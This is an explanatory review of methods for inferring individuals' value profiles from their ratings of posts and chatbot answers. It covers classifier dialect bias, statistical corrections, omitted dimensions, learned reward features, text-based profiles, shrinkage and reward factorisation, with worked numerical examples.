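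Newer models still have the bias. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 pairs of messages with identical content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). All 19 language models tested judged the AAVE versions to be angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine. Eighteen also judged the AAVE versions to be toxic more often, by an average of 9 points. The models included GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use to score values. Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, so the gap could be smaller in everyday posts.

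*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Three African American speakers of AAVE supplied the reference labels for tweets with many features of the dialect. Among tweets that expressed no anger, SpanEmo labeled 25% of those in general American English as angry, compared with 60% of those in AAVE. Three people can't represent all speakers of a dialect, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, but the gap is large.

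More capable models don't help all groups equally. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems in 11 languages, on harmful and harmless posts that used similar words. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse at telling the posts apart than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

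None of these audits measured Schwartz values, but Yeste and Rosso found that their classifier's errors on those values depend on the type of text. Among sentences that didn't express universal concern, it wrongly detected the value in 8.1% of those from party manifestos and 2.8% of those from news articles. When the value was present, the classifier was also more likely to detect it in manifestos. For someone who reads both manifestos and news, the score for universal concern would partly reflect whether a text is a manifesto.

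The effect of a classifier's errors on a profile depends on what the person reads. Suppose a classifier scores posts in AAVE two points too low on caring, and Ana and Ben both give every post a rating equal to half its true caring score.

| Post | In AAVE | True caring | Caring score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | no | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | yes | 4 | 2 | 2 |

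Ana sees only posts A and B, and her inferred weight on caring is 0.5, which is correct. Ben sees all four posts, and his inferred weight is 0.25. Someone who read only AAVE posts would, like Ana, get the correct weight, because the error would shift every score by the same amount. The error therefore distorts the profiles of people who read posts in more than one dialect.

The inferred weight can even have the wrong sign if the posts in AAVE are the more caring ones. Suppose Ben sees only post A and a post in AAVE with a true caring level of 3. The classifier gives the second post a score of 1, and Ben rates it 1.5. His ratings fall as the scores rise, so his inferred weight is −0.5 and he seems to dislike caring. A separate constant for AAVE posts would correct the weight in the four-post example, but the designer would have to know about the bias and be able to recognise the dialect. With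 only the two posts in Ben's example here, the designer could not separate the effect of caring from that of dialect.

A classifier's overall accuracy reveals little about such problems. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug trial in which the drug's true effect was 1.0 and three annotators recorded whether patients had a side effect.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
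|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate. The annotations in this simulation were the outcome of the regression, while the scores in a value profile are its inputs, but in both cases what matters is whether the errors correlate with something else in the analysis. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) reported this problem earlier in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, which used interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh about their hopes for their children. The errors of three language models varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed, enough to mislead later analysis. Those models are now old, but small classifiers trained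 on the researchers' own annotations were more accurate and less biased.

### Statistical corrections

The most general correction uses human labels for a random sample of posts. If a classifier's average caring score is 2.4 across 1,000 posts, and people's labels for 100 of them are on average 0.5 lower than the classifier's scores for the same posts, the corrected average is 1.9. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write it as a corrected value for each text:

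corrected value = g + (s/π)(Y − g).

Here g is the classifier's output, Y is the human label, π is the chance that a text is chosen for labelling, and s is 1 if it was chosen and 0 if not. Suppose the classifier gives a post 3 for caring, a person would give it 2, and each post has a one in ten chance of being chosen. The post's corrected value is 3 − (3 − 2)/0.1 = −7 if it is chosen and 3 if not. The average over many such posts is 0.1 × (−7) + 0.9 × 3 = 2, the human label, although neither value is sensible by itself.

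A designer would correct Ana's weights by applying the same idea to the quantities in the regression. Her caring scores have a variance of 2, but a large labelled sample would show that the true qualities have a variance of 1. Replacing the 2 with a 1 restores her weights to 1 and 0. If the errors also affected how the scores vary with the ratings, the designer would correct that too. A related method, design-based supervised learning, first trains a model on the labelled sample to predict the human labels from the classifier's output and other known facts about the text. It then corrects those predictions in the same way.

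Both methods need a sample chosen at random with known probabilities. Checking that the classifier agrees with people on some posts is not a substitute. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models that stand in for survey participants. A model that agrees well with people in one setting may still be systematically biased in another, whereas a statistical correction uses the human data to remove the bias under explicit assumptions. Törnberg adds that small validation samples are unlikely to reveal dialect bias.

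Battaglia and colleagues propose an analytic correction that calculates the bias and subtracts it. For yes-or-no labels, the calculation depends mainly on the false-positive rate, the share of texts that the classifier wrongly labels as expressing the quality. A designer can estimate this rate from a modest set of human labels, even if the full dataset is far larger. They also propose estimating the true qualities and the weights in a single model. This doesn't require human labels, but the designer must specify how the qualities produce the scores, and a mistake there can bias the weights again.

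Canen and Enamorado's method uses a second score instead of labels or such a model. Suppose a designer had two caring scores for each post, with independent errors. The variance of the first score includes its own error, but the covariance between the two scores includes only the true quality. If caring has a variance of 1, each error has a variance of 1, and Ana's weight is 1, ordinary regression on one score divides 1 by that score's variance of 2 and gives 0.5. Using the second score as what economists call an instrument divides 1 by the covariance of 1 and gives the correct weight. To get the second score, Canen and Enamorado randomly split the texts into two halves, match each text in one half with the most similar text in the other, and use the matched text's score.

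The method fails if the two scores share errors. When Canen and Enamorado gave all the texts in a simulation a common error, the method removed little of the bias: at a medium noise level, the typical error in the coefficient was 0.92, compared with 1.01 for ordinary regression. A classifier that misreads AAVE will misread two similar posts in the same way, so this method wouldn't correct dialect bias. Scoring the same post twice with the same model has a similar limitation. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more consistent but didn't make them as accurate as a second trained human grader's.

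Designers can also use the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. A post with a 51% probability of expressing tolerance gets the same label as one with a 99% probability. Wang and Li compared regressions using probabilities with regressions using labels, for three models and three collections of texts. Without human labels, the probabilities gave smaller errors in only five of the nine comparisons. With prediction-powered correction, they gave smaller errors in all nine, by 3% to 21%. With design-based supervised learning, they also gave smaller errors in all nine, but by 4% at most. In this study too, the annotations were the regression outcomes, so the size of the benefit for a value profile is unknown.

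### Why one person's profile is harder to correct

These methods were designed for questions about populations, where one labelled sample can support an analysis of thousands of people. For Ana's profile, the labels should reflect her reading of the posts, so she would have to supply them. Labelling 20 posts on all 19 values would take 380 judgements.

Even then, the correction would be imprecise, because an error variance estimated from 20 labelled posts is typically off by about a third. If the designer estimates the variance of Ana's caring errors as 0.68 instead of 1, and everything else is exact, Ana's corrected weights are 0.67 for caring and 0.20 for tradition. If the estimate is 1.32, they are 2.0 and −0.6, which is arguably worse than no correction, because Ana now seems to dislike tradition strongly. For all 19 values, the designer would need to estimate 19 error variances and 171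 covariances, plus any mixing between values.

Corrections that reduce bias usually increase random variation, so they tend to make estimates less accurate when there is little data. In Canen and Enamorado's low-noise simulation, the instruments gave a larger typical error than ordinary regression with 5,000 documents (0.25 compared with 0.18), and did better only with larger samples. Few people will ever rate even 5,000 posts. Yeste and Rosso found the same pattern when they used prediction-powered inference to compare languages. With about 22 annotated documents per language, it did better than simple counts on the clearest differences, but with about six it did worse.

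A designer could instead estimate the errors from many people's labels and apply the same correction to everyone. Yeste and Rosso tried something similar with languages, estimating how much their classifier shrank the differences between eight languages and using that figure to correct the differences between those languages and a ninth. The corrected differences were almost exactly the right size on average, but for individual languages they ranged from about half the right size for French to one and a half times for Hebrew. A shared correction could likewise be accurate for users on average and still leave Ana's profile wrong, particularly if she reads posts differently from most people or follows authors whose posts the classifier often mislabels.

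## How the choice of dimensions changes the inferred profile

Even an error-free classifier can score only the qualities on its designer's list. If Ana responds to a quality that isn't on the list, her reaction may be attributed to a listed quality instead.

Suppose Ana likes posts only for their humour, and the designer scores novelty but not humour. She rates eight posts, and most of the funny ones are also novel.

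| Post | Number of posts | Ana's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Funny and novel | 3 | 1 |
| Funny but not novel | 1 | 1 |
| Novel but not funny | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 |

Humour and novelty have a correlation of 0.5 in these posts. Ana rates the novel posts 0.75 on average and the others 0.25, so a regression gives novelty a weight of 0.5. The designer would say she values novelty, although novelty has no effect on her ratings.

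Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. With one scored dimension and one missing dimension, the fitted weight tends towards

true weight of the scored dimension + true weight of the missing dimension × (covariance of the two ÷ variance of the scored dimension).

For Ana, this is 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The bias is zero if the missing quality has no effect on her ratings or doesn't vary with the scored one. More ratings of similar posts would not reduce the bias.

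The size and direction of the bias depend on the feed. If Ana switched to a feed where most of the funny posts retold familiar jokes, the correlation might be −0.5. Her inferred weight on novelty would then also be −0.5, so she would seem to have begun to dislike novelty even though her taste hadn't changed.

Scoring humour as well would solve the problem if the scores were accurate. If half the variance in the humour scores were random error, novelty would still get a weight of 0.29 and humour only 0.43.

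A biased profile can also look psychologically plausible. Schwartz considers conflicts between certain values, such as tradition and hedonism, nearly universal, so a designer might take a profile that fits his circle of values as a sign that the method works. Suppose Ana wants only humour, which has a correlation of 0.5 with novelty and −0.3 with tradition, and novelty and tradition are uncorrelated. Her weights would be 0.5 for novelty and −0.3 for tradition, so she would look like a typical person who puts openness to change before conservation.

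### Two fixed lists

Schwartz's list comes from a theory of what people and societies need. Schwartz and colleagues tested it with a questionnaire given to 6,059 people in ten countries. The answers supported the distinction between the 19 values and largely supported their predicted circular order. This is good evidence that the list describes differences in what people say matters to them, but it doesn't show that the list covers their reasons for liking a post, which may include its humour, usefulness or accuracy.

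Kolluri and colleagues combined six existing lists to get the 78 values in the browser extension Alexandria, instead of choosing one theory. Three of the lists come from general theories of values, culture or needs, and three concern online platforms.

| Source | Basis of the original list | Original values | After filtering | In Alexandria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's value survey | Literature, a city sample, words for personality traits | 36 | 32 | 22 |
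| Hofstede's cultural dimensions | Surveys at IBM | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | Mainly clinical practice | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Values for recommender systems | About 40 experts | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Values of Reddit communities | Open-ended answers from 212 members | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Interactions on Weibo, a Chinese social network | Tourism marketers' posts and the responses to them | 28 | 24 | 23 |
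| Total | | 146 | 111 | 78 |

The researchers filtered out values that a classifier couldn't identify from a single post, such as "control over your recommender", which describes a platform, and "diversity of content", which describes a whole feed. They also removed values that depended heavily on personal judgement. These exclusions make sense for a tool that scores posts one at a time, but they leave out some reasons for a rating. If Ana likes a cartoon because it follows ten posts about an election, no score for the cartoon alone can reflect that reason.

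To merge overlapping values, the researchers scored posts from 100 users' feeds. Whenever two values had a correlation of at least 0.6, they kept only the one that came first on their list. They dropped happiness, for example, because it often occurred with "cheerful". But two values can appear in the same posts without mattering equally to a reader. In an earlier example, caring and tradition had a correlation of 0.6, but Ana responded only to caring. This rule would have merged the two, so her profile could not have shown that she was indifferent to tradition.

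The resulting list of 78 values covers most content, since fewer than 3% of the posts expressed none of them. It is harder to establish whether the list covers the values people want included. Kolluri and colleagues gave some participants only one of the six lists and asked which values were missing. Of the 84 answers that named a missing value, 55 had a counterpart among the 78. The values without a counterpart included wealth and "queerness". Schwartz's much shorter list does include wealth, under "resources", so a longer list doesn't necessarily contain everything in a shorter one.

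The same experiment shows that people's stated priorities also depend on the list. The 257 participants re-ranked their own X feeds by setting a weight between −1 and 1 for each value they cared about. Forty-four could use all 78 values, and the others could use only one of the original lists.

| Value | Average weight with one list | Average weight with all 78 values |
|---|---|---|
| Adding humour | 0.72 | 0.45 |
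| Equality | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| A world at peace | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| Collectivism | 0.40 | −0.10 |

Average weights differed significantly between the groups for 18 values, and 17 of those weights were closer to zero in the group with the full list. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people replaced broad values such as equality with more precise ones such as compassion or tolerance. Participants set these weights themselves, so classifier errors or a statistical fit can't explain the change.

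But some of the differences may have other causes. With 78 comparisons, chance alone would produce about four significant results at the usual 5% threshold. The extension also asked people who had the full list about five values at the start, including peace and collectivism, which may have affected the weights for those two values.

A longer list of dimensions leaves out less of what a person values. But the designer then has to estimate more weights from the same ratings, and more of the dimensions will overlap.

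### PrefPalette: style and values together

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether value dimensions help predict votes on Reddit by comparing predictions made with and without them. It used Schwartz's ten original values and nine style attributes: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy.

The researchers trained a small classifier for each attribute without human labels. A large language model rewrote each of 68,000 comments at five levels of the attribute, for example from least to most supportive, in rewrites meant to keep everything else the same. Each classifier learned to tell which of two versions had the higher level. On new rewritten texts, all 19 classifiers were right at least 98% of the time.

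That figure shows that the classifiers can recognise each attribute as the large model expresses it, but not that their scores match people's judgments of ordinary comments. The rewriting also didn't isolate the attributes completely. In the paper's example, the most supportive version of a comment is much longer and more emotional than the neutral one, so a classifier could learn to associate support with length.

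The main model receives a post and two comments on it and predicts which comment got more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). It combines its own representation of the text with a weighted average of the classifiers' internal representations. Li and colleagues tested it on 45 Reddit communities. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, where random guessing would give 50%.

| Community | No attributes | 9 style attributes | 10 values | All 19 |
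|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/humor | 87.3 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 91.4 |
| r/Conservative | 74.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| r/destiny2 (a video game) | 71.2 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Average of 45 communities | 83.7 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 84.9 |

The paper also reports a 46.6% relative improvement over GPT-4o (84.9% compared with 57.9%), but GPT-4o had only a prompt, with no training on the communities' votes. The comparison with the model that used no attributes is more informative. All 19 attributes together add 1.2 percentage points to that model's score and eliminate about 7% of its errors.

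Gains this small mean the model can predict most votes without explicit information about values. It may still detect values in the text, so the result doesn't show that values are irrelevant to voting. But the result gives little reason to treat the weights as the explanation for the votes.

The near tie between style and values further weakens that interpretation. They differ by 0.1 points, less than the variation of 0.2 to 0.4 points between training runs for the averages in the paper's main comparison. Once the model has the style attributes, adding values improves the result by only 0.4 points. Even in r/Conservative, a political community where values might be expected to matter most, style helps as much as values do.

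The values and the style attributes may partly measure the same thing, since a comment that expresses benevolence will often be supportive and empathetic too. If the designer had scored only the values, a preference for a friendly tone could have been mistaken for a preference for benevolence. The results in r/humor are consistent with this overlap. The values alone added 1.3 points there, but adding them to the style attributes made the predictions slightly worse.

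PrefPalette's weights also mean something different from Ana's. The model calculates a number eᵢ for each attribute and converts these into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₁₉)).

The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they show how much of the average comes from each attribute, but not whether the attribute raises or lowers a comment's votes. Ana's weights of 0.5 for caring and −0.25 for tradition would at best become shares of two-thirds and one-third. In r/2meirl4meirl, a community for bleak jokes about one's own life, tradition and humour have the largest weights, but these don't show whether members reward tradition or make fun of it.

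During training, Li and colleagues left out the attributes more and more often, up to 80% of the time, so that the model would learn to predict votes from the text alone. The finished model doesn't need the classifiers, and when it runs without them, it doesn't use the attributes. The weights therefore describe only how the model used the attributes in training.

To check the weights, the researchers compared four attributes with votes in r/AskHistorians, where verbosity and stimulation had large weights and security and power had small ones. Verbosity, measured by counting characters, correlated with votes at 0.12. Four annotators compared 100 pairs of comments for each of the other three attributes, and the correlations were 0.10 for stimulation, −0.04 for security and −0.06 for power. The order is as predicted, but with 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from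 about −0.10 to 0.29, so the check can't reliably distinguish stimulation from security. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human annotations have not directly validated the dimensions, and warn against treating them as objective truths.

All of these weights describe communities, so the model has none for an individual such as Ana. Votes in r/AskHistorians may favour long answers because most members like them, but Ana reads the same forum and prefers short ones.

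### Dimensions learned from many people's choices

A designer can avoid choosing a list by learning the dimensions from data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same weighted sum as a named profile, but leave the dimensions undefined at the start. The model is

predicted score of a response for person h = w_h · φ(response),

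where φ is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from the response and its prompt, and w_h is that person's list of weights. Training on many people's choices finds both φ and the weights. For a new person, the designer keeps φ fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes a simple logistic regression.

One experiment used simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 qualities of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model saw their choices but not the qualities. After ten choices from a new person, it predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Reusing dimensions from a model that hadn't distinguished between people did no better than using a single model for everyone. The dimensions therefore need to come from data that show who made each choice.

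Learned dimensions reflect the people in the training data, so they may still omit a quality that matters only to Ana. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the prediction error that approaches zero only as the number of people grows, however many choices each person makes. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a different person.

The larger problem for a value profile is that nobody knows what the learned dimensions mean. Barreto and colleagues write that each one can be interpreted as a criterion people use. But only 13 qualities had determined the choices, and their model handled varied tastes best with 32 or more dimensions, so the learned dimensions can't have matched those qualities one to one.

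Many different sets of dimensions can also produce identical predictions. Suppose a model has learned two dimensions, f₁ and f₂. Ana's weights are 1 and 1, and Ben's are −1 and 1. If we replace the dimensions with g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/2 and g₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/2, Ana's weights become 2 and 0, and Ben's become 0 and 2.

| Post | f₁, f₂ | g₁, g₂ | Ana's predicted score | Ben's predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
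| A | 4, 2 | 3, −1 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 0, 6 | 3, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2, 0 | 1, −1 | 2 | −2 |

Both versions predict the same scores for every possible post. For post A, Ana's score is 4 + 2 = 6 in the first version and 2 × 3 = 6 in the second. But the two versions describe the people differently. In the first, they agree about one dimension and disagree about the other, while in the second, each responds to a dimension that the other ignores.

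This change turns the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them. For any rotation R, (Rw)·(Rφ) = w·φ, so rotating the dimensions and everyone's weights together changes no prediction, and collecting more choices cannot show which version is right. If a designer names f₁ "novelty" after looking at the posts that score highest on it, the name depends on where training happened to place the axes.

A designer can add a rule that settles which axes to use. Luo, Yang and colleagues do this for their decomposed reward models in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025). They start with 550,000 pairs of responses and subtract a language model's representation of each rejected response from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a separate scorer, or "head".

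This rule picks out one set of axes, but it doesn't ensure that they correspond to values. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so the same component could stand for humour or for seriousness. Principal component analysis treats a difference and its negative alike, so reversing every choice in the data would leave the axes unchanged. The axes therefore mainly describe how the two responses in a pair tend to differ. The data also pool everyone's choices, so people may not disagree along a given axis.

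*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, calls decomposed reward models "highly interpretable". The evidence is that different heads do best on different tests. In one model, head 9 was right on 96% of a humour test, while an ordinary single-head reward model was right on 69%. But head 9 was also among the best on user-friendliness, and in a second model other heads came first on both tests. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine each head to identify what it represents.

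They also tried heads that pointed in random directions. For each of five attributes, including humour and scientific rigour, they used five example choices to weight each of 100 heads. The table shows the average accuracy on the other choices.

| Heads | Smaller model (Gemma, 2B) | Larger model (Llama 3, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
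| 100 random heads, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The principal components did best with both models, so they are useful for prediction. But with the smaller model, one set of random heads achieved about 70% of the principal components' improvement over a single head. Much of the benefit can come from having many directions to combine, whether or not they are meaningful. The same could be true of PrefPalette's small gains. Replacing its value classifiers with classifiers for irrelevant qualities would help show how much the values contribute.

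### Profiles written as text

A designer can also describe a person's values in words, without a list of dimensions. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) give a language model some of a person's ratings and ask it to describe the values that could explain them. A second model reads the description and predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers call these descriptions value profiles, although they contain no weights.

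A written description of Ana's values could include things that a weighted sum can't, such as that she likes old customs when somebody is being kind or, even if nobody had thought to score humour, that she likes jokes. She could also read the description and correct it.

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much of the useful information in a person's ratings a description retains. They trained one predictor with no information about the person, one with the original ratings as examples, and one with the description. They scored each predictor by its loss, a penalty that is larger when the predictor gives a lower probability to the person's actual answer. If the loss were 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the examples and 0.86 with the description, the description would have kept 0.14 of the 0.20 improvement, or 70%.

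Descriptions written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the original ratings on the four largest of six datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. In the moral dataset, each "rater" was a value, right or duty instead of a person, so that result is weaker evidence about describing individuals. The descriptions predicted ratings better than demographic information did, except for political opinions, where knowing a person's politics was especially useful. The original ratings were still the best predictor overall, so turning them into descriptions loses some information.

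To test whether the descriptions were meaningful, the researchers showed Gemini two of them and the predictions based on each, and asked which predictions went with which description. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, one description stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty, and Gemini had to match them to judgements about refusing a vaccine. The researchers chose pairs that led to very different predictions, which made the task easier. The test shows that the predictions follow sensibly from the descriptions, but it doesn't check whether the descriptions are true of the person.

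A language model can easily write a profile that claims more than the ratings support. Sorensen and colleagues point out that different values may explain the same ratings, in which case the model may guess arbitrarily. They did not ask people whether the profiles represent them well, leaving that to future work.

Their results suggest that some of the personal detail is unnecessary for prediction. For political opinions and toxic language, the predictions were about as good when they replaced the individual descriptions with eight shared ones and assigned each person to the best match. Details that distinguish one person from others in the same group may still be true, but the accuracy of the predictions is not evidence for them.

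A description can also lead to good predictions through stereotypes. If a profile describes somebody as economically conservative, the second model can use what it has learned about conservatives to predict the person's views on other subjects. Those predictions may often be right, even if the person's ratings never covered those subjects.

A language model might write that Ana "enjoys fresh, unexpected humour", but her ratings of the eight posts don't support "fresh" or "unexpected". She gave the funny post that wasn't novel the same rating as the other posts she liked, and she gave 0 to the novel post that wasn't funny. The phrase sounds plausible because most of the posts she liked were both funny and novel. A designer could test such a phrase by deleting it and checking whether the description gets worse at predicting ratings that weren't used to write it. The test would need posts that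 are funny without being novel, and Ana has rated only one.

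## What can be inferred from a few ratings

Most people leave too few ratings to support a separate weight for each of 19 values. PRISM, the dataset of chatbot comparisons used to test Drift on six users, averages about 19.5 comparisons per person and has only about ten for some people, according to Yu and colleagues, whose own list has 42 attributes. Kim and colleagues, who built Drift, decided that no PRISM user had given enough answers to build a reliable reference model of their preferences.

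The number of comparisons can also overstate how much information they contain. People in PRISM began each conversation by rating up to four answers to the same prompt (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Four answers form six pairs, but only three of the six score differences are independent. If we know how much A's score differs from B's and B's from C's, we also know how much A's differs from C's.

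### Many profiles, one set of ratings

When a person has given fewer independent ratings than there are values to infer, many profiles fit the ratings equally well. For example, if a designer scores posts on three values and Ana has rated two posts, her ratings can't determine a single profile.

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Achievement | Ana's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer wins an award for running a food bank | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
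| A family shop has record sales in its hundredth year | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Several sets of weights reproduce both of Ana's ratings. She may care only about kindness, with weights of 0.5 for caring and 0 for tradition and achievement. She may admire success and dislike tradition, with weights of 0 for caring, −0.5 for tradition and 0.5 for achievement. Or she may like kindness and tradition and dislike success, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. For a new post that scores 2 for achievement and 0 for the other two values, these sets of weights predict ratings of 0, 1 and −1, respectively.

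A designer can still predict some of Ana's ratings correctly without knowing any of her weights. For example, all three profiles yield a rating of 1 for a post that scores 2, 2 and 4, because each of those scores is the sum of the corresponding scores of the two posts Ana rated.

Choices contain less information than numerical ratings. If the score differences in 19 pairs are independent, every possible set of choices has a 19-value profile that reproduces it, even if the choices were made by tossing a coin. With 38 pairs, half of all possible sets still have such a profile, by a standard counting argument. A perfect fit to 19.5 comparisons is therefore almost no evidence that a profile is right.

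Other people's answers can only partly make up for the shortage. *One for All* (2022) studies a related model, in which each person has an ideal item and prefers whatever is closest to it. Everyone measures closeness in the same way, so researchers can learn that measure by pooling many people's answers. But to locate their own ideal item, each person must still give at least as many independent answers as there are dimensions. With fewer, many ideal items fit the answers equally well. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that if everyone gives far too few answers, even data from infinitely many people generally reveal nothing about the shared measure. The exception is when the items themselves vary in only a few ways.

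### Shrinkage towards the average

To choose among the profiles that fit, a designer has to add an assumption. The usual one is that Ana is probably similar to other people. The designer estimates the average weight in the population and moves Ana's weight towards it, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and standardised to a variance of 1, the best estimate is

average + n/(n + k) × (raw weight − average).

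The raw weight is what a regression on Ana's ratings alone would give, and n is the number of ratings. The constant k is the variance of the noise in a rating divided by the variance of the weight across people. Shrinkage is strong when ratings are noisy or people differ little.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and people's weights on tradition have a variance of 0.05, so k is 20. The average weight is 0.25, but Ana's is −0.25, which puts her in roughly the lowest 1% of people.

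| Ratings | Share of the deviation kept | Ana's estimated weight, on average | 95% interval around the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | ±0.44 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | ±0.39 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | ±0.31 |
| 180 | 0.9 | −0.20 | ±0.14 |

After five ratings, Ana seems to like posts about tradition. After 20, she seems indifferent, and her dislike becomes clear only after many more. Inferring values is harder in real feeds than in this example because the scores overlap.

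Shrinkage is still the right choice if the aim is a small error across the whole population. With 20 ratings, it halves the average squared error, from 0.05 to 0.025. People near the average gain the most. The error falls to 0.0125 for somebody exactly at the average but rises to 0.075 for Ana. With 20 ratings, the interval would also contain Ana's true weight only about 70% of the time, although the intervals contain the true weight for 95% of people overall.

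The result also depends on whose average the designer uses. Kirk and colleagues note that PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. A system that shrinks its estimates towards their average would make people from other backgrounds look more like those participants than they are.

Designers can instead shrink the estimate of a person's values towards those of similar people. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into clusters and scores an answer by combining a person's own inferred criteria with those of the most similar users. This step also averages several attempts at inferring the person's own criteria, and it raised accuracy by about 3%. It could help Ana if her cluster contains other people who dislike tradition, but the system has to choose the cluster from her few ratings.

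### Shared base functions and chosen questions

Another way to manage with few ratings is to estimate fewer weights. Reward factorisation does this with a handful of learned dimensions, called base functions, which are like the reward features of Barreto and colleagues. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

PReF starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Each filled cell records which answer the person chose. A standard matrix method finds a few patterns that roughly reproduce the table, and these provide starting values for the base functions and the weights. The researchers then adjust both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. For a new person, they fit only the weights, as Barreto and colleagues do.

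PReF also chooses which pair of answers to show next. It picks the pair whose predicted outcome could change most, given how uncertain the person's weights still are. Suppose the base functions are the familiar values, and Ana has made four choices between posts that differed by 2 points on caring and not at all on tradition, each with a predicted probability of about 50%. Each choice adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1 to the information about caring. If the penalty adds 1 to each dimension, the totals are 5 for caring and 1 for tradition. The uncertainty about a new pair that differs by 2 points on one dimension is 2 divided by the square root of that dimension's total, which gives 0.89 for caring and 2 for tradition. PReF would therefore choose a pair that differs on tradition. A language model can write two answers that differ in the required direction, so PReF doesn't need to find an existing pair.

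In tests on simulated users, 15 chosen questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 users by having a language model play people with two traits each, such as a taste for long answers. A model judged PReF's answers better than unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five choices from the user, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. The researchers also used PRISM, but had to add simulated choices because its real participants hadn't judged the same pairs. With 40 answers per person, using more than six base functions brought little benefit.

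Simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones here. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant in their study and rank four chatbots after reading that participant's conversations. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity much better than it reproduced individual choices.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices. The first 15 set the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 were between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's standard one. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But they never saw answers personalised for somebody else, and the result would look much the same if most people liked the same changes, such as a friendlier tone.

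Using a few base functions makes the weights easier to estimate, but it has the same drawback as Alexandria's merging of overlapping values. If one base function covers both caring and tolerance, no number of answers can show that Ana values only caring.

### Disputed gains on PRISM

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use a similar factorisation but require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. They tested it on PRISM with fewer than four training examples per person. For people whose choices weren't used to learn the base functions, LoRe predicted 71% of choices correctly, compared with 61% for a single model shared by everyone.

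Two later papers, each introducing its own method, compared LoRe with a shared model on the same dataset and found no such advantage. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for new people.

| Who ran the test | Shared model | LoRe | The later paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | – |
| Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
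| Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

Two separate teams later found LoRe slightly worse than the shared model, so its ten-point gain is doubtful, although the underlying language models differed and the teams had an interest in showing that their own methods were better. Those new methods improve on the shared model by only 1.0 and 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues also tested PReF on simulated users with very diverse tastes. It was right 94% of the time for users in the training data but only 81% for new users, while the shared model scored about 90% for both.

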